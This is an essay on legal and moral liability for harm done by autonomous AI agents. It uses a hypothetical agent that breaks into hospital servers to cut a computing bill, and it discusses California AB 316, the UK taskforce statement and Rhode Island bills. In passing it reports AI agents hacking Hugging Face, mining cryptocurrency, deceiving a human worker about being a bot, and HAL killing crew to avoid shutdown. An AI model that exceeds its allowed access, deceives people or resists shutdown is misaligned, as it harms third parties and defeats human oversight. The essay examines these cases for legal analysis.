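Their objection was stronger in 2021 than it is now. After the Hugging Face attack and AISI's tests, a developer can hardly say that nobody knew agents might break into strangers' computers to finish a task. Nobody may be to blame for the first accident of a given kind, but it warns developers about the next. In the large version of the hospital example, blame would therefore depend heavily on timing. If agents broke into all 1,000 hospitals in one night, the developer would have had no chance to learn from the first break-in. If the break-ins took six months, it would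 have a poor excuse for the later ones.

*Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes another way to close the gap, in which a person volunteers to take responsibility for a machine's future actions in return for the prestige of high office. Danaher considers a similar rule for senior managers, modelled on military command responsibility, and points out that it can be harsh. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' crimes, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know of them. Consent would make such a rule a fairer way to decide who pays, but it could not make an innocent person guilty, because guilt cannot be transferred as a debt can.

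Where humans were at fault, proving it is still a problem. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, worry that an agent's autonomy hides the human choices behind it. In their example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. They propose that courts use how the system pursued its goal as a stand-in for intent, the consequences it predicted as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety measures as a stand-in for care. Courts would then map the links between the system and everyone who trained, adapted, deployed or used it, and divide the fault among them.

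In the hospital example, logs might show that the agent had identified the servers as belonging to a hospital and that none of its safeguards checked whether it had permission to enter. That would be good evidence against whichever company was responsible for the safeguards. But if both companies took proper care, there would be no fault for the method to uncover.

### Blame and three other things a victim may be owed

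Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is at least four problems. Matthias's is a gap in culpability, where nobody deserves blame. There is a gap in moral accountability when people cannot explain what they did, as when a doctor cannot give the reasons for a diagnosis from an AI system. There is a gap in public accountability when officials rely on private software that citizens cannot examine. The last is a gap in active responsibility, where engineers and managers don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it. Large organisations had such problems long before AI, because many people each contribute a little to the outcome.

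For compensation, separating blame from the duties to explain the harm, repair it and prevent it from happening again is more useful. Each has a different basis, so one can apply where another does not. The table covers the case where both companies in the hospital example took reasonable care.

| | Basis | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | Doing wrong, on purpose or through carelessness | Neither company |
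| Duty to explain | Causing harm through an activity that calls for precautions | Both companies, each for its own decisions |
| Duty to repair | A close enough connection to the loss | The firm that ran the agent and the developer that trained it |
| Duty to prevent a repetition | Being able to reduce the risk | Mainly the developer, which can retrain the model |

Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that someone can have a duty to explain a harm without being at fault for it. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to act as if the death had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask what happened, and he has to answer, because he caused a kind of harm that every driver has a duty to guard against. The reasoning comes from the legal philosopher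 John Gardner. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach as planned still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow. Likewise, a driver who could not prevent the death can still account for it to the family.

When Kiener replaces the driver with an AI system, more people have to answer for the harm. The engineers, testers, compliance staff, interface designers and users all played a part and all had precautions to take. Kiener therefore speaks of an abundance of responsibility, which brings practical difficulties. For example, each person may leave the answering to the others. Kiener distinguishes this duty to answer from strict liability, so the duty alone does not entitle the hospital to compensation.

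Goetze comes closer to a duty to pay, arguing that computing professionals may be blameless for what their systems do and still have to take responsibility for it, because their agency is entangled with the systems they designed. Goetze dismisses liability laws as a workaround, since a legislature can order somebody to pay without showing why it should be that person. Entanglement supplies that reason but does not fix an amount, and individual engineers could not pay $20 million. The duty makes more sense if it falls on the company that employed them and sold the product.

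### Repair without blame in the hospital example

Suppose the logistics firm chose a reputable agent and gave it only the permissions it needed, and the developer had tested the model for break-ins and found none. Then nobody deserves punishment, but the $20 million is still gone. The patients had no say in the use of the agent and gained nothing from it. The firm used it to save money and the developer was paid for the model, which is a good reason for the two companies to bear the loss.

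The law already takes this approach to some animals. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that the law usually traces harm done by things that are not legal persons back to a legal person, in some cases without requiring fault.

The main objection to making the companies pay is that a large bill for an accident that reasonable care would not have prevented feels like a punishment, and this one would bankrupt the firm. But if the companies do not pay, blameless patients bear the loss, and they are much less able to insure against rogue agents or to make the agents safer.

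The damage a firm has to repair can also be out of proportion to its blame. Two firms that run the same agent with equal care are equally to blame, if they are to blame at all. But if one firm's agent breaks into a hospital's computers and the other's breaks into a disused test computer, the first firm could have $20 million of damage to repair and the second almost none.

The logistics firm could not cover all the losses, even if it had a moral duty to do so. If it handed over its entire $5 million in proportion to the losses, the hospital would receive $3 million and the patients $2 million, leaving them $9 million and $6 million short. Ordinary negligence law would not force either company to pay, because in this version neither was careless.

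Even full payment can leave victims without an explanation, because companies often settle claims without admitting liability. A patient might receive every dollar and never learn why an agent told to cut a computing bill entered a hospital's servers. Kiener describes an "expressive harm" that people suffer when whoever injured them fails to respond properly. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes how people who have been harmed want recognition, an apology and a change in future behaviour. Hugging Face likewise sought explanation and prevention when it asked OpenAI for records and for help with defences.

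A careful company could offer most of this honestly. Kiener thinks it can be enough for the driver to say that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control. Lawyers may discourage even that, for fear that the other side will use it in court. A careless company also owes victims an admission, and a settlement that avoids one weakens the pressure to improve. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. In a passage quoted in *Find the Gap*, Tigard argues that people often hold others to account to help them learn from their mistakes, not necessarily because they deserve to suffer.

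Matthias has since put more weight on the power of the companies involved. In The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023), he argued that nobody will close the gap without taking on the largest technology firms, such as Google and Apple, and people so wealthy that breaking rules has no consequences that matter to them. A company of that size could easily afford to compensate the hospital and its patients in full, and it might well prefer that to explaining in public what went wrong.

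## California's rule that an AI's autonomy is no defence

In California, a company sued by a victim of its AI agent can no longer use the agent's independence as a defence, although philosophers still disagree about whether a company is to blame for harm caused by an agent it could not control. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46, with effect from 1 January 2026. The final text passed the Senate by 38 to 0 and the Assembly by 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

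### What the section rules out

The section applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI. In the hospital example, that would include the developer, the logistics firm, and any company in between that had adapted the model. The definition of AI is broad enough to cover search engines as well as the most advanced models. A defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". It may still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

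Legislators acted without a known case of this defence succeeding, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which takes its example of an attempt from Canada. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after flying. When the airline refused to pay, it argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

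### Why the rule creates no liability

Supporters mainly argued that a victim who can blame only the machine gets no compensation. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out in a letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), that AI has no bank account or liability insurance. It compared the rule to dog-bite cases, in which a negligent owner cannot shift the blame to the dog.

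TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill would create strict liability by excluding arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained that legislators were barring a defence before anyone had settled when victims could sue.

The hospital still has to prove everything it had to prove before, including carelessness in a negligence claim, so TechNet was wrong about strict liability. Staff made this point in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), and one group of supporters conceded that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove.

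TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had a better point when they warned in June 2025 that a court might exclude all evidence of the AI's behaviour, even when it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The Senate then added a subsection that protects evidence on those three matters. According to the Children's Advocacy Institute, the amendments removed the opposition to the bill.

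They also left an ambiguity. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a staff analysis of the final text, still describes the bill as meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably. But the text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, and courts follow clear text. The most sensible reading is that a company cannot treat the agent's decision as an independent cause that breaks the link between the company's own conduct and the harm, as a stranger's crime sometimes does. On that reading, the company can still argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen such harm. Defence lawyers will no doubt try to present the barred argument as one about foreseeability.

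No court decision applying the section had been reported by early December 2026. In its suit against OpenAI, California blames the company's lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026), so that case also depends on what humans did.

### The hospital's negligence claim, step by step

Suppose the hospital is in California, and it and its patients sue both companies for negligence. They have to prove a duty of care, a breach, causation and damage. Foreseeability is relevant to several of these elements.

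Duty should be the easiest element of negligence to establish. California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The California Assembly's staff considered a hypothetical case in which a company skips recommended tests of its navigation software to save money, and a car running the software accelerates at a road closure and injures a pedestrian. The staff readily concluded that the company owed a duty to the general public.

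The pedestrian can prove a breach by pointing to the skipped tests. The hospital must also prove a breach. It could argue that the logistics firm's agent did not need unrestricted internet access to cut a computing bill. To succeed against the developer, it would have to find a fault in the training, testing or safeguards. If both companies took reasonable care, the claim fails because there was no breach, and section 1714.46 makes no difference.

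The hospital must also show that the carelessness was a substantial factor in causing its loss. This is fairly simple for a missing network restriction, because the restriction would have kept the agent away from the hospital's servers. It is harder for a missing safety test, because the developer can reply that the test would have found nothing. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares this problem with medical malpractice, where it can be uncertain how much a treatment would have affected the patient's recovery. Courts have found ways to handle that uncertainty, and Herbosch argues that they can extend those methods to AI.

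The hospital could have serious trouble showing the kind of damage that negligence law compensates, though its injured patients would not. Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their income. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. If the agent only occupied the hospital's servers, the defendants could argue that the hospital's $12 million loss was purely financial too. The hospital would reply that the agent had damaged its computers or data.

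The defendants could also argue that the hospital protected its servers badly. If the jury assigned a quarter of the fault to the hospital, its compensation would fall from $12 million to $9 million.

If both companies were careless, section 1431.2 of the Civil Code lets the victims collect all their economic losses, such as repair costs and medical bills, from either company. For pain and suffering, each company pays only its own share. The table assumes that the developer can pay and that the hospital was not at fault.

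| Outcome | Victims receive | Victims' remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company was careless, or the harm was unforeseeable | $0 | $20 million |
| Only the logistics firm was careless | $5 million | $15 million |
| The developer was careless | Up to $20 million | Possibly nothing |
| The developer was careless, but the hospital's loss was purely financial | Up to $8 million | At least $12 million |

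### How exactly a company must foresee the harm

The developer's staff might truthfully testify that they never imagined an agent would take over a hospital's servers when asked to find savings. That testimony would be a strong defence if liability required the company to foresee the exact path to the harm, but a weak one if it had to foresee only the general kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how American courts choose between these standards at three stages of a negligence claim.

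Courts generally do not require a defendant to have foreseen the exact injury in order to find a breach of duty. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They are equally negligent because each exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

A further test, called proximate cause, prevents liability for remote consequences. The harm must be of the same general kind as the risk the defendant should have foreseen. A claim can fail if the type of injury was unforeseeable, if events took an unexpected course, or if the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger. But courts can interpret foreseeability broadly in victims' favour. In a New York case from 1938, a taxi crashed into a building and dislodged a stone, which fell while the taxi was being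 removed and killed a bystander. The court held that the death was foreseeable. A court might likewise find harm foreseeable when an AI agent breaks into a hospital's servers by an unusual route.

States differ most over duty, which a judge decides before the jury considers the rest of the case. Judges in Arizona and Wisconsin leave foreseeability out of this decision. New York's courts look closely at the facts of the individual case, which gives defendants a chance to end the case early. In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules surgery gives a heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. In a state like New York, the developer could argue that nobody could have predicted that particular error, and might win without a trial.

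Abungu proposes that judges ask only whether the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of the developer's agent injured someone. If so, the developer owed a duty, and the jury decides whether the developer was careless and whether the harm was too remote. This would change less in California than in New York, because California's supreme court had already told judges in *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011) to consider foreseeability in broad terms when they decide on duty, and to leave the details of the accident to the jury. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would help the patients but not a hospital with purely financial losses.

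Abungu justifies the change by arguing that developers choose to make their systems unpredictable. They could use simple decision trees that people can read, but they prefer neural networks that perform better and are much harder to interpret. They also choose to let agents find their own way to a reward. On this view, a company should not escape liability because of unpredictability it engineered.

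This argument has some force, but it supports a stricter rule than Abungu proposes. A readable decision tree could not do an agent's work, so the developer's choice was whether to build the agent at all. If choosing to build it is reason enough to make a developer pay for unexpected harm, then careful developers should pay as well as careless ones, which is strict liability. Abungu would instead let the developer show the jury that it took reasonable care.

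Legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from the question of duty, partly because people cannot take precautions against something they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability still matters at the later stages, and that developers can take general precautions, such as using more transparent models, without knowing which accident those precautions will prevent.

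### What published incidents change

In the hospital example, an agent breaks into an outsider's computers to get something useful for its task. A few years ago, a developer could have called this kind of harm speculation. In May 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had only milder examples to cite, in which AI systems pursued a goal by unwelcome means but did not break into computers. One system scored points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and crashing into other boats. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, claimed to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a test designed to keep out bots.

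ROME's mining, the AISI tests and especially the Hugging Face attack are much closer to the hospital example. Courts judge defendants by what they knew or should have known at the time, so two developers with identical training methods could face different verdicts if one's agent broke into a hospital in 2024 and the other's did so in December 2026. The patients' injuries would not be much harder to foresee than the break-in, because it is well known that patients can suffer when a hospital's computers fail.

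A logistics firm cannot be expected to follow AI research as closely as a developer does, but the Hugging Face attack was international news. A warning from the developer would matter even more. If the developer had told customers to restrict their agents' network access and the firm had ignored the advice, the firm would look careless and the developer's legal position would improve.

Developers that publish reports of their agents' misbehaviour give future claimants evidence that the developers knew about the danger. Negligence law could therefore discourage the openness that helps other companies avoid accidents. Keeping quiet does not remove this risk, because claimants can demand internal records once a case is under way. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, a public-interest law nonprofit has sued OpenAI in California, arguing that the company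 knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to restrain them.

### Proving what careful training would have been

As break-ins become easier to foresee, the dispute will move to what a careful developer should have done to prevent them. No settled standard exists for training an agent not to adopt harmful intermediate goals. The developer would probably say it used the same methods as its competitors. Abungu notes that American courts do not treat industry custom as a complete answer, because a whole industry can be careless. Still, the hospital would need an expert who could describe a better method and explain why it would have prevented the break-in.

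Safeguards outside the model are easier to argue about than training. A jury can follow evidence like OpenAI's comparison of its models with and without their usual precautions. A similar comparison for training could require the developer to retrain the model differently, which would be extremely expensive, and an outsider would lack the data and computers to do it.

Courts sometimes shift the burden of proof when a defendant's conduct has left the victim without evidence. Abungu cites two California cases. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired in the same direction, and the man they injured could not tell whose shot had hit his eye. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign. In both cases, the court required the defendants to disprove causation. The hospital could ask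 for the same treatment if the developer had kept poor records of its tests. But the plaintiffs in those cases had already shown that the defendants were careless, so the cases would help the hospital prove causation but not breach.

### Judging the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, start from a related problem. Some legal claims depend on intent, and a company might escape them by using an AI program, which does not have intentions as humans do, instead of a person.

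To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a human to have acted purposely, knowingly or recklessly, they would also have courts ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program had taken reasonable care. Any stricter standard already in law, such as the one for people who manage other people's money, would still apply when an AI does the work.

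They argue that the law considers a person's mental state mainly to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the US Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats had some understanding that the words were threatening, because fear of prosecution might otherwise deter lawful speech. AI programs have no political liberty to protect and do not fear prosecution.

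Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, but the duties they list for defamation would also suit agents. Those duties are to choose training material carefully, build in filters, test thoroughly and keep updating systems as new threats appear. The duty to update would be especially useful to the hospital, because a developer that had changed nothing after the Hugging Face attack would have trouble defending itself. The proposal would also help with claims under anti-hacking laws that require an intentional break-in, though legislators would probably have to amend those laws first.

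The main objection is that agents may no longer be "without intentions" in the sense that matters to the law. Gervais and Nay conclude from their experiments that courts should treat some AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes. An agent that recognises a server as a hospital's and breaks in anyway seems more like an employee who does wrong than a faulty product. Ayres and Balkin partly allow for this objection, because they limit their claim to the AI that existed when they wrote and would let courts presume intention anyway.

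The standard that applies to the companies matters more to the hospital. Ayres and Balkin compare a company that uses AI to a vicariously liable employer, but most of their detailed rules require only reasonable care. Under those rules, the hospital and its patients would get nothing if both companies were careful. They could at least collect the logistics firm's $5 million if the law treated the firm as the agent's employer.

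## Liability like an employer's: English and American views

Lawyers disagree about whether even a careful operator can be vicariously liable for its AI agent, as an employer is for an employee. A panel of English legal experts has concluded that English law does not allow this, because an AI agent is not a person. Several American scholars think courts should attribute the agent's conduct to whoever put it to work.

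### What an employer pays for, and the frolic exception

To make an employer vicariously liable, the victim must prove that the employee committed a wrong, such as negligence or assault, and that the wrong was connected closely enough with the job. The usual justification is that the employer profits from the work, creates its risks and can insure against them. American lawyers call the rule *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer".

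Employers are liable only for harm connected with the employee's job. In 1834 an English judge, Baron Parke, said that a master would not be liable for a servant who was "going on a frolic of his own", and lawyers still use "frolic" for an errand that has nothing to do with the employer's business. An employee who disobeys orders is not necessarily on a frolic. In an 1862 case, a London bus company had told its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver obstructed a rival anyway and caused an accident, and the company was liable because he had been competing for passengers on its behalf.

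An employer's liability can depend on the employee's motive. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an auditor who had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. Morrisons had given him the data for his work, but he leaked it because of a grudge against the company. The American rule in the Restatement (Third) of Agency is similar, placing an act outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

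The victim of a human employee's frolic can still sue the employee, though few employees could pay $20 million. If an operator escaped liability because its AI agent was on a frolic, the victim could not sue the agent instead. Operators would use the frolic exception most often when an agent generated its own goal, since nobody instructed or intended it, and their defence would be stronger the further the agent strayed from its task.

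### HAL as the agent of no one

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, used HAL, the computer that runs the spaceship in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to illustrate the problem. Two astronauts agree to shut HAL down if it is wrong about a faulty antenna. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating crew members, and refuses to let the survivor, Dave, back on board. Vladeck imagined Dave returning to Earth and demanding compensation for the deaths.

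If bad design or programming had caused the killings, existing law would almost certainly make HAL's creators pay. But Vladeck also considered the case where nobody had made a mistake and HAL's conduct was an unforeseen by-product of teaching machines to think. In law, an agent that defies its principal (the person it acts for) and pursues its own ends is no longer acting as an agent. Vladeck argued that HAL had stopped being anyone's agent at some point before it turned murderous. Dave could not sue HAL either, because HAL is not a legal person.

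HAL's conduct is less clearly a frolic than Vladeck suggests. HAL told Dave that shutting it down would jeopardise the mission, and its owners wanted the mission carried out. Under the American rule, which Vladeck quotes, even a serious wrong can be part of the job if the employee meant it to serve the employer.

The agent in the hospital example is in a similar position, because the firm had asked it to cut the computing bill and it broke into the servers to do so. ROME's cryptocurrency mining looks much more like a frolic, since it didn't help with the task or anything else the researchers wanted. The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify, because most of the agents were trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, but some gave up their own tasks to help other agents. A court would have to infer each agent's purpose from its logs, which may be incomplete or misleading.

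Vladeck proposed setting agency aside and having courts infer that a driverless car was defective if it crashed for no discoverable reason, even if there was strong evidence against a defect. The companies that designed and built the car could then share the cost of compensation, in what Vladeck called a form of court-compelled insurance. In the hospital example, a similar rule would direct the victims' claims to the developer rather than the logistics firm.

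### The English legal statement

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a 130-page statement on liability for AI harms under English private law. The taskforce is a government-backed panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. Its statement is not binding, but the lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* expect it to strongly influence courts. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the drafters deliberately avoided giving an opinion on what the law should be.

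The statement covers only non-deliberate harm, meaning harm that the people responsible for the AI did not set out to cause, so it includes harm from self-generated goals. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists several subjects that the statement excludes, including data protection. If the agent in the hospital example had exposed patients' records, the statement would offer no guidance on the patients' claims under data protection law.

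The taskforce starts from the premise that an AI is not a legal person and so cannot be liable. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that one party can be vicariously liable only for a wrong for which another legal person is liable, so nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI does. On this view, an English court would never need to ask whether the agent had been on a frolic of its own. A company can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

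The taskforce did find something close to an employer's liability in English law's non-delegable duties. A person who owes such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains liable if it goes wrong. For example, employers must provide a safe system of work, and hospitals must treat their patients safely. In the taskforce's example, an NHS trust, which runs public hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and a fault in the tool harms a patient. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, and could then ask the developer to contribute.

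Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) note in *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* that non-delegable duties are rare. In the ordinary case they describe, the contractor was negligent, so it is uncertain whether the trust would have to pay if the developer had been careful too. The logistics firm owes no such duty to strangers. The hospital owes one to its patients, but it had not entrusted their care to the logistics firm's agent, so the patients probably could not rely on that duty.

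The taskforce also considered cases in which several careless parties contribute to one harm and the victim cannot show that any one of them made the difference. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution over a threshold. English courts can hold each party liable for a "material contribution" to the damage, and the taskforce saw no reason in principle why they could not do the same with AI. But each party must have breached a duty of care, so the rule does not help victims who cannot prove carelessness.

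### When a careful operator's victim goes unpaid

In a sentence of the statement that seems much more favourable to victims, the taskforce considered it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". However, Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places this conclusion in the taskforce's discussion of causation, which concerns whether the AI's own decision breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm.

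Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the taskforce compared an autonomous AI to a child, whose actions usually do not break that link even when they are deliberate. But in English law, parents are not automatically liable for what their children do, and the victim normally has to show that the parents supervised the child badly. Likewise, the hospital would have to show that one of the companies had been careless with the agent. This is much the same result as under California's rule that an AI's autonomy is no defence.

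Lavy acknowledged that respondents to the taskforce's consultation had asked about "liability gaps". One arises when an AI causes harm even though the decision to use it was reasonable. According to the statement, as quoted by Freshfields, without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The UK's strict liability for defective products would not fill this gap, because it does not apply to pure software.

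When a careful operator's AI harms someone, the victim is therefore likely to go uncompensated if they have no contract with the companies, nobody owes them a non-delegable duty, the AI is pure software and the developer was careful too. The hospital example meets these conditions when neither company was at fault. If the developer was careless, the victims would have a claim, but perhaps a difficult one. The taskforce thought that developers of general-purpose models would usually not be liable for unforeseeable uses. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also conceded that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless the law develops.

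### How American scholars would attribute the agent's conduct

American law has the same difficulty with software that is not a legal person. Gervais and Nay think courts can avoid this difficulty, because they need only decide who is responsible for the agent's conduct, not what the agent is. Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. This approach would not give the agent any rights.

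For Gervais and Nay, the principal is whoever delegated the work to the agent, which in the hospital example is the logistics firm. The system prompt, the standing instructions given to the agent, would define the scope of its job. If the prompt sets a broad task, the job includes everything the agent does in service of that task, even acts the operator would have forbidden. They also argue that greater autonomy should shift more of the risk to the principal, who chose to delegate and often knows the system better than outsiders do.

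The London bus company case suggests that an operator should not be able to reduce its liability by adding "do nothing unlawful" to the prompt. The company had told its driver how to do his job, but his job was still to compete for passengers, just as the agent's job was still to cut the computing bill. If an agent took over the hospital's servers to mine cryptocurrency and this served no purpose of the firm's, it would probably be acting outside its job even on Gervais and Nay's approach. The victims would then have to prove negligence.

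Lior, in *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021), also compares AI systems to agents with human principals, and favours strict liability for the principal. Even a careful operator would have to pay under this approach too. But if the law treats AI systems like employees, the frolic exception would also apply unless courts or legislators exclude it.

Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), likewise hold humans responsible for what AI agents do and reject legal personhood for agents. This general principle does not settle whether the responsible human is at the developer or the operator. They think unauthorised acts are unlikely because the ways programs interact offer opportunities to control an agent. For example, a booking website can refuse a request it does not recognise. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence against relying on such controls, because agents that break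 into a system do not need it to accept their requests.

Unlike the views above, *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) directly answers the taskforce's objection that an AI cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. It proposes a new legal category of agents that are not legal persons. Whoever deploys such a machine would be liable for the wrongful harm it causes "in the course of deployment". Huberman notes that negligence law judges people's conduct, not their inner character. A court could therefore find that an agent's conduct fell below the standard expected of a person, as breaking into a hospital's servers plainly would, without deciding whether the agent has a mind.

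Huberman's proposal is the most complete of these, but courts or legislators would have to create the new category. English courts have already extended vicarious liability to relationships that resemble employment, but the wrongdoer in those cases was always a person.

### The hospital example on both views

The table compares what the hospital and its patients would receive in total. It assumes that the law compensates all their losses and that the developer can pay. The American column follows Gervais and Nay's approach, which is a proposal, not settled law.

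| | English statement | American proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies were careful | $0 | $5 million |
| Both were careful, and the agent's goal had nothing to do with its task | $0 | Probably $0 |
| Only the logistics firm was careless | $5 million | $5 million |
| The developer was careless | Up to $20 million | Up to $20 million |

Treating the firm as an employer makes a difference only when both companies were careful and the agent was still doing its job. In the large version, the amount victims receive depends on how many firms ran the agents. If 1,000 firms with $5 million each ran one agent apiece, the victims would receive $5 billion of their $20 billion. If a single firm with $5 million ran all the agents, the victims would receive $5 million in total, or $5,000 for each hospital.

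### A small operator and a disposition it could not change

The logistics firm could have restricted what the agent could reach, but it could not have retrained the model. If the firm had taken sensible precautions and the agent broke into the hospital anyway, the firm would still lose everything it owned under vicarious liability. The developer would pay nothing unless someone proved it had been careless, although only the developer could remove the same disposition from every other copy of the agent.

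Employers cannot redesign their employees either, but they can interview people, get to know them over years and dismiss the ones who cause trouble. A firm that rents an AI agent knows much less about it than the developer does, and its competitors may be renting the same model. If 1,000 firms each had one incident with that model, none could see the pattern from its own records.

In theory, the firm could pass the cost on by insisting on a contract in which the developer promised to cover such losses, but a small customer has little bargaining power. A&O Shearman describes even companies that build applications on other companies' models as a "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass liability on to the model's developer. The firm also could not rely on a claim for contribution, because English law allows one only against someone who is liable for the same damage, and a careful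 developer would not be liable.

Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users according to what each decides, but they give no formula.

English employment cases offer one possible model. In 2005 the Court of Appeal held two companies vicariously liable for a worker whom one had supplied to the other, after he damaged a factory's sprinkler system and caused a flood. The companies had to share the cost equally. If courts treated an AI agent as a worker whom the developer had lent to the logistics firm operating it, the hospital and its patients could claim the full $20 million from either company. The logistics firm could pay only $5 million of its $10 million share, so the developer would pay $15 million. The developer would also be liable for wrongs by its agents at every other customer, however careful it had been, which is very close to strict liability.

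## Strict liability for developers: the Rhode Island bill

Rhode Island legislators have considered making an AI developer pay for some of the harm its agents do, no matter how careful the developer was. The latest bill, House bill H 8052, is titled *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026). It revised H 5224, a 2025 bill of the same title with a Senate counterpart, S 0358. None of the three bills became law.

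Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, helped write the 2025 bills. He stated their underlying principle in *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (Weil, 2025): if a human would owe compensation for doing what the AI did, the victim should be able to recover it from someone. This is close to an employer's liability for an employee, with the developer in the employer's place. The agent does not have to be a legal person, and the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the agent was pursuing its own purposes instead of its assigned work.

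### Which developers and which victims

H 5224 applied only to very large models. The developer had to have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train the model, at a cost of over $100 million, or have done a large amount of further training on such a model. H 8052 has no size threshold. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who trains an AI system or fine-tunes one, which means training an existing model on additional data. A two-person start-up that fine-tunes a free model would therefore count.

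H 8052 also keeps the term "covered model", which the 2025 bill used for the large models, but omits its definition. Both of the developer's defences depend on this term. A court would probably read it as covering any AI system, though a claimant could argue that the defences no longer apply to anything.

H 5224 protected only people who were not using the model because, as Weil explained in testimony, they had not chosen to take the risk. H 8052 drops this limit, so the logistics firm in the hospital example could also sue if the agent wiped its database. The hospital and its patients are non-users and would qualify under either bill.

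Another change might help the hospital. The 2025 bill covered only the types of harm that count in an ordinary negligence claim, and purely financial losses often do not count. H 8052 covers "all injuries" but does not define an injury.

### What the victim must prove

Under H 8052, the hospital would have to prove that the agent's conduct caused its loss, and that the same conduct by an adult of sound mind would have been negligence, an intentional tort or a crime. (A tort is a wrong for which the victim can sue for compensation.) Breaking into a hospital's servers easily passes this test. The hospital would not have to prove that the developer was at fault in how it trained or tested the model.

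Under the bill, the developer is not liable if the user, or an intermediate company that modified the system, intended the agent's conduct or caused it through negligence. H 5224 had a wider exclusion, for conduct that the user or such a company "could have reasonably anticipated". Each publicised incident would have weakened victims' protection under that wording. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, a developer could have argued that any firm running an agent should anticipate a break-in. The 2026 wording is better for victims because a firm can know about a small risk and still take proper care, in which case it is not negligent.

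It still leads to an odd result in the hospital example. The table assumes that the developer can pay and that the bill covers all the losses.

| Who was careless | Victims receive under H 8052 |
|---|---|
| Neither company | $20 million |
| Only the developer | $20 million |
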